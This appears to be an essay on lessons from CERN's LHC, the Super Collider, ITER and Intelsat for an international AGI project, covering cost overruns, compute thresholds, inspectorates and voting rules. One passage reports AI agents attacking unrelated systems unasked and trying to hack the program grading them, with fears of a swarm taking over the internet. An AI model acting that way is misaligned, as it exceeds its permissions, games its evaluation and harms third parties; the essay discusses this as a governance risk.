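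CERN was no more candid in its early estimates. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN from 1994 to 1998, described how they were made in an interview with Riordan, *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* (2010). His predecessor, Carlo Rubbia, had told the member states that the machine would cost about 1.9 billion Swiss francs, but in 1993 CERN's engineers put it at about 2.8 billion. Llewellyn Smith thought the members would never approve that much, so his team simplified the design, which reduced the actual cost. The team also chose inflation assumptions that made the new figure of about 2.4 billion look closer to Rubbia's, and moved the cost of excavating the experimental halls around to disguise what they were doing.

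The CERN Council, on which the member governments sit, gave the LHC final approval in December 1996 and cut CERN's budget at the same meeting. Luciano Maiani, the next director-general, recalled in the interview *The LHC Timeline* (2017) that the cut was 600–700 million francs over the construction period and that "everybody immediately forgot about the cut". The LHC's budget of 2.6 billion francs had no reserve for unexpected costs.

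In summer 2001, manufacturers' bids for the LHC's magnets came in about 30% higher than CERN had expected. Maiani asked his staff to add up everything the LHC would need, and in September he told the members that the shortfall was 850 million francs, or about $514 million. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists the main items, including 180 million for magnet assembly, 150 million for unplanned prototypes, 150 million for outside contractors and 120 million for computing. Non-member countries had also contributed 50 million less than planned. Only 480 million of the shortfall was for things in the original LHC budget, and CERN had meant to absorb the rest in its general spending.

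The Dutch delegate asked Maiani to resign. The British delegate, Ian Halliday, asked "How did they get into this without warning us earlier?" In December the Council approved CERN's budget for 2002 but froze 5% of it, 53 million francs, until the managers produced a plan (CERN 2001). The Council also set up an external review under Robert Aymar, who was then leading the design of ITER. The review's other members included scientists and financial managers, one of them from Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory.

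Aymar's committee blamed CERN's managers for the crisis but judged the machine technically sound, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). Its 20 or so recommendations included counting staff salaries as part of costs and regularly comparing spending with the work completed. CERN had therefore been building its machine without the kind of cost control that American auditors had demanded in Texas. Poor cost tracking damaged the Super Collider's reputation, but it can't by itself explain why only that project was cancelled.

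### How CERN paid

CERN took most of the money from other research. The managers proposed to redeploy 500 million francs to the LHC, and the Council made the machine its "all-out priority", according to CERN (2002). CERN ran two older accelerators less often and planned to shut both down for at least a year from 2005. It also cut research on future machines to a minimum. Some physicists thought the cuts went too far. Alvaro De Rújula, a theorist at CERN, said that cutting both current research and development "may be suicidal".

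The rest came from moving the start from 2005 or 2006 to 2007 and spreading the payments until 2010. The members had again heard a firmer position than Maiani, the director-general, held. In late 2001 he told *Physics Today* that a delay to ease the finances "would not be acceptable", but he later recalled that he had been considering one since October of that year, and that slow deliveries of superconducting cable made it unavoidable anyway.

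CERN also borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank, which let it pay its suppliers when the magnets arrived. CERN still had to cover the overrun itself, because it had to repay the loan with interest. The Council had foreseen borrowing when it approved the LHC in 1996, according to CERN's announcement of the loan (2002).

The LHC started in September 2008 and broke down within days, when an electrical fault damaged dozens of magnets. Repairs took more than a year. Riordan puts the LHC's total cost near $10 billion, including salaries and in-kind contributions.

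### Steady money and yearly votes

A treaty binds CERN's members. The Council sets one budget for the whole laboratory, and each country pays a share based on its national income. In *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN*, Schopper (2015) describes the bargain he accepted as director-general in 1981. CERN would get a roughly constant annual budget and had to build its new collider within it, whatever went wrong. In return, the Council let the managers decide how to spend the money. All the members had to take part in the collider, and the same condition later applied to the LHC.

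Under this system, no parliament held a separate vote on the LHC each year. When Germany wanted to pay less in 1996 because of the cost of reunification, other members insisted that any reduction apply to all of them. CERN lost a lot of money as a result, but Germany could not save money by abandoning the LHC alone.

CERN's steady budget also let it fund a new machine by taking longer to build it. Suppose a laboratory receives 1 billion francs a year and needs 700 million for salaries and upkeep. Each extra year of construction then provides another 300 million for the machine. Schopper's managers had a slogan for this, "time is our contingency". The Texas laboratory existed only to build the collider, so its overheads counted towards the project's cost, and each year of delay added about $400 million. Some of CERN's advantage came from accounting, since it left salaries out of the LHC's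 cost. But the governments were going to pay those salaries anyway, so the delay did not require new money from them.

If Congress responded to the Super Collider's problems by giving it less money than planned, the schedule slipped and its total cost rose, which gave opponents a stronger argument the following year. Members of Congress could also make the laboratory's director testify under oath about overruns. CERN's leaders answered only to the Council, which usually worked by consensus and in private.

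### An old laboratory and a new one

CERN already owned a 27 km tunnel. It had dug the tunnel in the 1980s for an earlier collider, LEP, and made it longer than LEP needed so that a proton machine could replace LEP. CERN also had people who had worked together for decades and smaller accelerators to feed the LHC.

The Americans had similar advantages at Fermilab but chose a new site at Waxahachie, near Dallas. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that this added about $2 billion, including the cost of assembling a new staff. The Energy Department's estimates, which left out the value of Fermilab's staff, ranged from $495 million to $1.03 billion. Many senior physicists didn't want to move to Texas, which is one reason the new laboratory relied so much on engineers from the weapons industry.

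Riordan doubts that building the collider at Fermilab was politically possible, because every state wanted a chance at a project worth more than $5 billion. Texas also promised up to $1 billion of its own money. Building at a new site was expensive, but it may have helped persuade Congress to approve the project.

An existing laboratory also has other work it can give up. In 2000 physicists at LEP, CERN's older collider, thought they might be seeing the first signs of the Higgs boson and asked to run it for another year. Stopping the LHC's excavation contractors for that year would have cost about 120 million francs. Maiani offered to take the risk if the Council would pay, but the Council refused and he shut LEP down. The signs turned out to be misleading, though he couldn't have known that for certain. The Super Collider's managers had no older machine to shut down, so they could save money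 only by cutting the collider itself, and they considered postponing one of its two main detectors.

### When did the partners join?

The Reagan administration launched the Super Collider to restore American leadership in particle physics. Schopper recalls that when European and Japanese representatives asked whether they could still discuss the design, the head of the American delegation told them "you join or leave it". The Americans later asked Japan for more than a billion dollars towards the machine, though Japanese physicists had played little part in planning it.

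CERN did better, although it did not invite outside countries to design the LHC from the beginning either. Its engineers had settled the main features by the end of 1993, before it sought money from non-members. Riordan stresses that CERN won commitments from Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States before the final approval in 1996, although the formal American agreement came a year later. The Americans were unhappy about the 1996 budget cut because they had insisted that their money should improve the machine, not let CERN's members pay less.

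The more important difference is that CERN's members had governed the project throughout and were paying for most of it. Outside money helped CERN build the full machine in one step instead of two. When non-members later gave 50 million francs less than expected, CERN could cope, whereas the Super Collider was $1.3 billion short.

The non-member countries that helped pay for the LHC also got something useful in return. Japanese firms won orders for superconducting cable, and Fermilab built magnets for the LHC with equipment it had acquired for the Super Collider.

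### Other explanations

The Cold War had ended by the time Congress voted on the Super Collider, so the project had lost one of its original arguments. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) emphasizes how the end of the Cold War shifted priorities towards reducing the deficit. Many new members of Congress also wanted something visible to cut. CERN's crisis happened in Europe in a different decade.

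Other scientists also turned against the Super Collider. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in another branch of physics, and others argued publicly that it was taking money from better research. European scientists had similar worries about CERN, but they could raise them with the ministries that sat on its Council. That probably made their opposition quieter and gave CERN a reason to keep its plans modest.

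Size may have mattered more than any of this. CERN's shortfall equalled about ten months of its budget. Between 1991 and 1993, the Super Collider's estimated cost rose by an amount at least five times what Congress gave it for 1993. Riordan's main conclusion is that the machine was too large for one country to build. He thinks its designers chose such a high energy mainly for political reasons, because a smaller collider would have been too close to what CERN could build in its existing tunnel. In 1990 a panel of American physicists rejected a proposal to save hundreds of millions of dollars by lowering the energy by an eighth. The LHC later found the Higgs boson at about a fifth of the energy planned for the Super Collider.

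Accounts also differ on why Japan didn't contribute money. Llewellyn Smith believed Japan never intended to pay, whereas Riordan thought the United States could have obtained about $1 billion. In early 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, wanted President Clinton to write to Japan asking for the money, but he never sent the letter. White House staff had advised against it, partly because the National Security Council feared Japan would think the collider mattered more to Washington than aid to Russia.

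Like the collider, the space station was expensive and depended on Congress for money each year. In June 1993 the House spared it by a single vote, the same week it voted against the collider, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). A project could therefore survive yearly votes, but its survival depended heavily on luck.

The two cases also aren't independent. The Super Collider's cancellation left the LHC without a rival and made American physicists and their funding available to it. If Congress had finished the Super Collider, CERN's members might never have approved the LHC, let alone rescued it. There is good evidence that steady funding and an existing laboratory helped CERN absorb its overrun, but not enough to show that the Super Collider would have survived with the same advantages.

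### Steady funding for an AI project

A joint AI project would benefit from some of CERN's protection. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would own 52% of the project. If Congress paid for that share in yearly instalments, a US election could ruin the project for every other country involved. A multi-year funding commitment would reduce this risk and let managers admit to a problem without fearing that the next vote would close the laboratory.

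CERN's use of delay to cope with rising costs would be much harder to copy. One physicist there said in 2001 that a delay was acceptable because the LHC had no competition. A sole legal developer such as MAGIC could perhaps say the same, as long as the ban on other developers held, but a European laboratory competing with private companies might balance its budget by taking two extra years and then find that nobody wanted its model.

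Steady funding also protects projects that ought to stop. In 2001 CERN's members argued about how to pay for the LHC, but there is little sign that they seriously considered abandoning it. Hermann Schunck, the German vice-president of the Council, was certain that "everybody involved will do everything not to endanger the LHC." This turned out well because the machine was sound. The same loyalty would be dangerous in an AGI project if its researchers found that their newest system was deceiving them. Congress's yearly vote was a crude safeguard, but it let the House stop the Super Collider when the Senate, the Energy Department and the contractor all wanted to continue.

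The members of an AGI project could try to get both kinds of protection by guaranteeing the laboratory's basic budget for several years and releasing the money for large training runs separately. CERN's Council did something similar on a small scale when it approved the 2002 budget but held back 5%. A freeze on training money would have to be much larger to matter, but the laboratory could still pay its staff during it, including the safety researchers who would have to find out what had gone wrong. The members should also set aside money for closing the project down, since it took $640 million just to begin closing the Super Collider in Texas.

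## Does this record apply to AI, and does it argue against a joint developer?

The earlier projects are a good guide to how governments behave when they pay for something together, but a much poorer one to what happens when the product can be sold, stolen or used in a war. They also don't settle whether governments should build AGI at all, or inspect the companies already trying to.

### What AI shares with the earlier projects

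Frontier AI is at least as expensive as big science. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. EFAI, the new European laboratory, has starting funds of just over €1 billion, which Anthropic would spend in about ten days at that rate. EFAI will also have time on public computers, but even with that it will have far fewer resources than Anthropic.

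There are also few qualified suppliers. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. Nuclear goods are less concentrated, with six to 59 manufacturers for each export-controlled type. A joint AI project would therefore have few alternatives if it fell out with its chipmaker.

Members' motives would probably be even more divided than at ITER, where governments wanted factory orders as well as a reactor. In an AI project, some governments would want safety, others an industry, and others a share of any military advantage. Unlike CERN's members, they might also worry that a partner would use the project's results against them. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that superintelligent AI could cancel out a nuclear deterrent by finding an enemy's submarines or building an impenetrable missile defence. Analysts disagree about whether that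 is possible, but a government that took it seriously would be reluctant to leave control to its partners.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Colliders and fusion reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Few, and mostly public | Private companies that already lead the field |
| Value of the result | Mainly knowledge, with some industrial benefits | Commercial and military |
| Openness | Scientists publish designs and results | Companies keep their methods secret |
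| Pace | Years or decades | Months |
| Copying | A rival has to build another machine | Anyone who gets the model weights can run the model |

The difference in pace weakens the analogy most. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, falls about 13-fold a year, four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing fell. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full study from the research group Epoch AI, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and estimates that the cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023.

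These figures are for using a finished model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. Suppose a joint project aims to match its rivals on price and delivers what it promised, but two years late. If the trend continues, rivals will by then offer the same performance for 1/169 of the price. Because the project's own computing would also get cheaper during the delay, it might stay within budget even as its product lost almost all its value.

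The other large difference is that an AI model, unlike a collider, can be stolen, because anyone who copies its weights has the product. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had reached the third of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Stopping a hostile government would take the fourth or fifth level.

More secrecy is only a partial answer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. In one, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He expects that ideas would leak even from an AI laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations. Secrecy would also shut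 out critics like those who helped correct the Human Brain Project.

The earlier lessons about faulty contributions, conflicts of interest and steady funding still apply despite these differences. Most of the lessons that don't carry over apply only when delays do little harm.

### The danger of finishing on time

A late collider mainly harms its own budget, and even the LHC's breakdown in 2008 damaged only the machine. An AGI project could do its worst harm by producing a system that nobody could control, even if it finished on time and within budget.

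*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes a small example from 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. The agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a more capable swarm with the same failings could have been catastrophic, and worries that within 6–12 months one could take over the entire internet. OpenAI is a competitor of Anthropic, but he says similar, milder incidents have happened at his own company.

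Members would not learn from an ordinary progress report that an AGI project had cut its safety testing. If managers replaced a three-month safety test with a two-week one, the schedule and cost indices that ITER uses would both improve.

Cost and schedule are therefore the wrong main measures of success for an AGI project. They are still useful warnings, because a project that is late and short of money will be tempted to cut testing. A better measure would start from the properties members want the finished system to have. Forethought's draft treaty calls models safe if developers have tested them extensively to minimise the risk of losing control, and if the models can't help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, such as making a new bioweapon. It calls them secure if even a state can't steal them. These conditions are hard to check, but a project that met them two years late would still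 have done what its members needed.

Delay can be dangerous, though. If a joint project is late and a less careful developer builds AGI first, the project's members will have funded it without getting the influence they wanted. Stafford and colleagues, in a work that Hatz reviews, model a technology race and find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In their model, spending on safety can even raise the risk, because developers then deploy immature systems sooner.

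### How low would a ban have to reach?

Being slow would not be a problem for a joint developer if nobody else were allowed to train comparable systems, which is the purpose of the 10^27-operation limit in Forethought's draft treaty. Belfield explains that regulators use operations as a proxy for danger because they can know the size of a training run in advance, but often can't find out what a model can do until developers have trained it.

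This stand-in now works badly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the company trains its models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is less than a tenth of Forethought's limit. If the treaty had been in force, a company in a member country could have trained any of those models without asking permission.

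Fairly modest institutions could carry out a run of 10^26 operations. EFAI expects 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, EFAI would have about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year and could finish such a run in eight or nine months. The 11,400 chips would draw roughly 16 megawatts, a three-hundredth of what Belfield thought the data centre for a frontier run might need in 2030. Belfield's case for governing AI through computing power depends on the infrastructure being huge and visible, and an installation of this size would be much easier to hide.

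EFAI would still lack Anthropic's methods. At $3 per GPU hour, the run itself would cost about $210 million, roughly 2% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. Much of the rest of that spending presumably goes on serving customers and on the experiments that made the run so efficient. But methods leak, and an outsider who obtained them would not need Anthropic's budget to use them.

The discovery alarmed some supporters of international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens by calling it really bad news for most proposals that rely on verifying computing power. One of these, Plan A, would publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter thinks covert projects must now be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

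Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that "most" allows exceptions. He guesses that Anthropic's more powerful Fable model took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that its next very large model, which the company has delayed until January 2027, could take 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, Forethought's limit would not have covered Fable but would cover its successor. He also guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third, so developers could now match the original Fable with 10^26 operations.

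Forethought foresaw the general problem, and its draft lets the project change the limit as methods improve. The limit would have to fall a long way. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Belfield, by contrast, had expected thresholds to rise over time so that they affected only a few of the largest systems.

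Lowering a threshold is tolerable when crossing it means filing a report and running some tests, but a country that crosses Forethought's threshold without permission loses its AI-related trade. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, the treaty would forbid outsiders to train a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which took about twice that many. Universities and small companies will be able to afford runs of that size, if they can't already. The ban would then affect far more organisations, and each would have a stronger reason to resent it.

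Other measures are also incomplete. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer who faced a limit on loss could do more second-stage training.

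*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) favours restricting the computing power that companies use for research, because researchers must test ideas to learn which ones work. Companies could less easily get around such a rule by training more efficiently. But inspectors would need to know what a company was doing with its chips all year, which they could hardly learn from outside the building.

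### The case for inspecting instead of building

Many people who want governments to control AI would rather have them inspect it than build it. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries with civilian nuclear programmes aren't secretly making weapons. Governments would first agree on red lines, things no developer may do. An obvious candidate is letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, which Kaplan says developers must avoid. An inspectorate would then check that everyone complied.

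Supporters of this approach argue that the world has enough laboratories but too little enforcement. A public developer would give the companies no reason to be careful if it trailed them, and would be another competitor if it caught up. Merging all the leading developers would remove the competition but would be much harder to arrange than a short list of prohibitions.

The history of big science favours the inspectorate here. It would need staff, legal powers and access to perhaps five or ten companies, but it would have very little to build. Even if it cost three times its estimate, the members would barely notice the expense. It would also have no model of its own to finish, so its director would not have to choose between meeting a deadline and issuing a warning.

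Belfield compares four possible institutions, of which only the last would develop AI:

| Institution | Main task |
|---|---|
| National regulation | Make companies report large training runs in advance, assess the risks and eventually get approval |
| International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA | Set common standards, check that countries enforce them and help to share the benefits |
| Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Stop exports of advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency has not certified |
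| Partnership between the US, its allies and companies | Train frontier models at shared, heavily guarded sites |

Belfield sees them as parts of one system, and thinks the partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects led by big technology companies or a single state. But the other three could work without it. The main reward for cooperating in all four is access to advanced chips. The Claude figures therefore weaken the case for the whole scheme, including the inspectorate, because a country that needs fewer chips has less to lose by staying out.

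A voluntary form of inspection has already begun. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. These evaluators could see how a company was training its models, whatever the size of the training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had started working with some evaluators by November, and also calls for laws on testing, auditing and the speed of AI development. Amodei wants inspection to slow the race without ending it, because he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

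*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection is fair, because a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. This arrangement would become an inspectorate only if governments made it compulsory.

Inspection also has more basic weaknesses. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. An inspectorate would also leave several closely matched companies in competition. If it found a danger they all shared, it would have to stop all of them at once, or the first to stop would fall behind.

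Governments might not agree to it either. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline requires much less cooperation than inspections would, and running a laboratory together would require even more.

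### What would a joint developer add?

Brundage makes the best argument for a joint developer, which is that a project far enough ahead of its rivals could take its time over safety. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Amodei, who isn't proposing a joint project, believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, because researchers can learn a lot from studying current models.

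Forethought's way of getting this lead is to make training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but would gladly make that trade if developers gained the ability to stop and start.

The size of the lead depends on how quickly outsiders' methods improve. If each year they need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach a given level of capability, a project with ten times their computing power would be about two years ahead (log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1), and one with three times as much would be a year ahead. If methods improved tenfold each year, the same projects would be ahead by one year and by less than six months. This assumes that outsiders know the same methods as the project and buy no more chips. The lead would be shorter if they bought more chips, and longer if good security kept the project's methods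 from them.

A lead of a year or two would be worth having, but a joint developer that worked at ITER's pace could use it all up on arguments between members and have no time left for safety.

Forethought would address the worry about bureaucracy by having the project hire one or more existing companies to do the development and decide most questions by simple majority. Brundage similarly thinks the project should leave to companies anything they do better, such as making chips. He also warns against voting rules that hold everyone to the lowest common denominator, since a member with a secret AI project could vote for delays while it caught up.

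Hiring a company would probably avoid the worst of ITER's slowness, but it would also recreate the Super Collider's problem, in which officials had to supervise a contractor that knew far more than they did about the state of the work. An AI company would have commercial reasons to withhold some of that knowledge.

Concentrated power is the more serious worry, because a project that succeeds makes it worse. Brundage answers that governments can put the technology in one place and still spread control over it. For example, electricity companies are often monopolies, but governments require them to serve everyone. He suggests that the riskiest decisions should need approval from more people, and that randomly chosen members of the public could make some of them. He admits that combining central capabilities with shared control doesn't always work. He also points out that AI may concentrate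 power without any joint project, so a joint project should be compared with a few companies or one government holding that power.

Forethought's plan relies on each member country fearing domination by its partners and therefore insisting on checks and balances. This is plausible for a coalition of democracies, but it does little to reassure anyone outside it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review, say the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that a plan that locks in one country's advantage can't be expected to look fair to that country's rivals. China could easily see Forethought's plan the same way, since it would not be a founder and the United States would hold most of the votes.

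### Which should come first?

A joint developer with a monopoly would need an inspectorate to check that outsiders are obeying the ban, but an inspectorate can work without a joint developer. This is a good reason to start with the inspectorate, even for people who eventually want both. If inspectors couldn't detect a dangerous training run, governments would learn that a ban was unenforceable before spending hundreds of billions on a project that depended on one.

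The record is the strongest evidence against a joint developer that tries to beat the companies without a ban on rival development. Shared control would slow it down, and it would have no protected lead to make up for that. The record is weaker evidence against EFAI, because its founders want it to do research that companies neglect, and it can succeed at that without winning a race. Slowness would matter less for a sole legal developer such as MAGIC, but only if the ban worked, and there would be no competitor to correct its mistakes.

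Starting with inspection is sensible, but governments may not have time to do things in that order. Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build, while Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026. After the atomic bomb, leaders seriously considered international control for only a few years, and several works that Hatz reviews predict similarly short opportunities for AI. Forethought wants a detailed plan ready in case politicians suddenly change their minds. A government that thinks a joint developer is a bad idea has the same reason to work out the developer's rules in advance, since it might have to join one in a hurry.

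## Who should decide, and by what votes?

A government deciding whether to join an international AGI project would want to know how easily its partners could outvote it and how easily one partner could hold up everyone else. A voting rule that reduces one risk usually increases the other. CERN, ITER and Intelsat chose very different compromises.

| | Votes | Routine decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
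| CERN | One per state | Simple majority | Two-thirds of the states voting on the budget, plus a test based on contributions |
| ITER, during construction | Europe 3, the six other members 1 each | Consensus if possible, otherwise 6 votes out of 9 | Same for the annual budget; unanimity for the total budget |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | By expected use; US about 60% | Majority of votes | Unanimity, or the US plus 12.5% (8.5% after 60 days) |
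| Intelsat, from 1973 | By actual use; US at most 40% | Majority of votes | Two-thirds of votes, or all the governors but three |

All three organisations tried to reach consensus before voting. The formal rules still mattered, because members knew from them what would happen if the talks failed.

### CERN: one state, one vote

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each country has one vote, although a rich country pays far more than a poor one of the same size. Two-thirds of all members must approve a new research programme, the choice of director-general and the scale of contributions. New members need unanimous approval. A country loses its vote if it falls more than two years behind on its payments.

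The large contributors later won some extra protection, which lets them delay a budget but not block it on their own. In a draft resolution, CERN explained that financial decisions "should be satisfactorily supported in terms of budgetary contributions". Under CERN's *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022), the committee that examines the budget can recommend it only if the countries in favour pay 70% of the contributions of those present and 51% of all contributions. Abstentions count as opposition in the 70% test. But if the committee refuses twice, CERN's (2023) rules of procedure allow the full Council to vote anyway.

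This makes annual budgets fairly easy to pass. No single country could have vetoed the draft budget for 2026, for example. CERN records that the Council approved it on the committee's recommendation while the laboratory had a cumulative deficit.

Approving the LHC was harder. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members voted for it, according to The Independent's *Delay hits 1bn particle collider*, but CERN noted that five of the 17 still had to confirm their votes with their governments. That left 12 firm votes, one short of the 13 needed for a two-thirds majority.

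Germany and Britain held back because they wanted the host states, France and Switzerland, to pay extra, as a British minister explained to Parliament (Hansard, 1994). They also disagreed with other members about how many votes should be needed to veto the figure used to set each year's budget. By November, a CERN leader was telling *Physics Today* that the Council's members didn't "seem to be getting along as well as they should".

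The Council approved the LHC by consensus on 16 December 1994 (CERN, 1994) and gave its final approval two years later. If the five countries had confirmed their votes, the others could probably have gone ahead without Germany and Britain. They waited, presumably because nobody wanted to start a 20-year project against the wishes of two of its main funders. The Council may face a similar choice in 2028, when it plans to decide on a new accelerator (Nikhef, *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*).

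### ITER: weighted votes and many vetoes

The weights in the table come from draft rules described in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). Europe pays about 45% of ITER's construction costs but has only a third of the votes. It needs three other members to pass anything, and the other six could outvote it if they all agreed. Once ITER is running, there will be 20 votes, and a decision will take 11 votes from at least four members. Europe, Japan and the United States will have 12 votes between them but will still need a fourth member.

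But the members kept the most important questions out of the weighted vote. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires them to agree unanimously on the director-general, the management structure, the total budget, each member's share of the cost, new members and amendments. Europe, as host, must also agree to decisions on safety and licensing.

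Appointing an outside assessor of the management doesn't require a unanimous vote, so no single member could have vetoed the 2013 review, which was very critical of the members' own council. Decisions on the total budget do require unanimity, which may help explain why the members have been slow to commit fully to the 2024 plan.

Unanimity also lets a member hold out for concessions. Before the agreement existed, Europe and Japan spent 18 months, from December 2003 to June 2005, in a stand-off over where to build the reactor. The deal that ended it included Europe's concessions on factory orders and the director-general, as well as €339 million from each side for joint fusion research in Japan. These terms were reasonable, but the members of a project with faster rivals might not have 18 months to bargain.

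### How Intelsat began and changed

Intelsat began as a Cold War project. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The Americans were behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. In May, Kennedy announced plans for a Moon landing and a worldwide satellite system.

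Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, which dominated American telephone service. AT&T was planning satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. It had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, which the government hoped to win over from the Soviet Union.

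In August 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up the system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers could own half of its shares and the public the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. The Americans kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where they expected developing countries to demand one vote each and feared that the Soviet Union would stall. They negotiated with the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but didn't have the technology.

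The countries signed an agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress had acted. They could move so fast partly because the agreement was temporary. The United States got control at the start, and the others got a promise to renegotiate once the American technical lead had shrunk.

Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, estimated from its long-distance telephone traffic. Calls between the mainland United States and Hawaii counted, which raised the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1%. New members could receive up to 17% of the votes in total, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. That would reduce a 60.1% share to 49.9%, but Forethought says the American share could never fall below 50.5%. The starting share was probably closer to 61%, which would shrink to 50.6%.

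Fourteen kinds of important decision needed either unanimity or the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed at least some European support. For a few of these decisions, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them.

With this much control, the United States easily got its preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth and work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

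Changing who ran Intelsat took much longer. Comsat managed the system and cast the American votes, so the other members couldn't replace it without its consent. Talks on a permanent agreement opened in February 1969 with so many competing plans that the delegates set up a committee to narrow them down. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and a final conference settled the text in May 1971. The agreement took effect in February 1973, four years after the talks began.

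The new agreement limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. It also let members set up regional satellite systems, which the interim agreement had not allowed. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the board could decide important matters with two-thirds of the votes or with the support of all but three governors. The United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but the other governors could now overrule it if it had fewer than three allies on the board.

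A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 but stayed small. Intelsat faced more serious competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It couldn't charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to court developing countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

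The renegotiation gave the other members more power because everyone had expected their bargaining position to improve. In an AGI project, the other members' position could weaken instead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance grows. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the permanent arrangements could come as late as five years after AGI, when the country with the most control might need partners less than before. Prospective members should therefore assume that the interim voting rule could last.

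### Counting the votes in Forethought's plan

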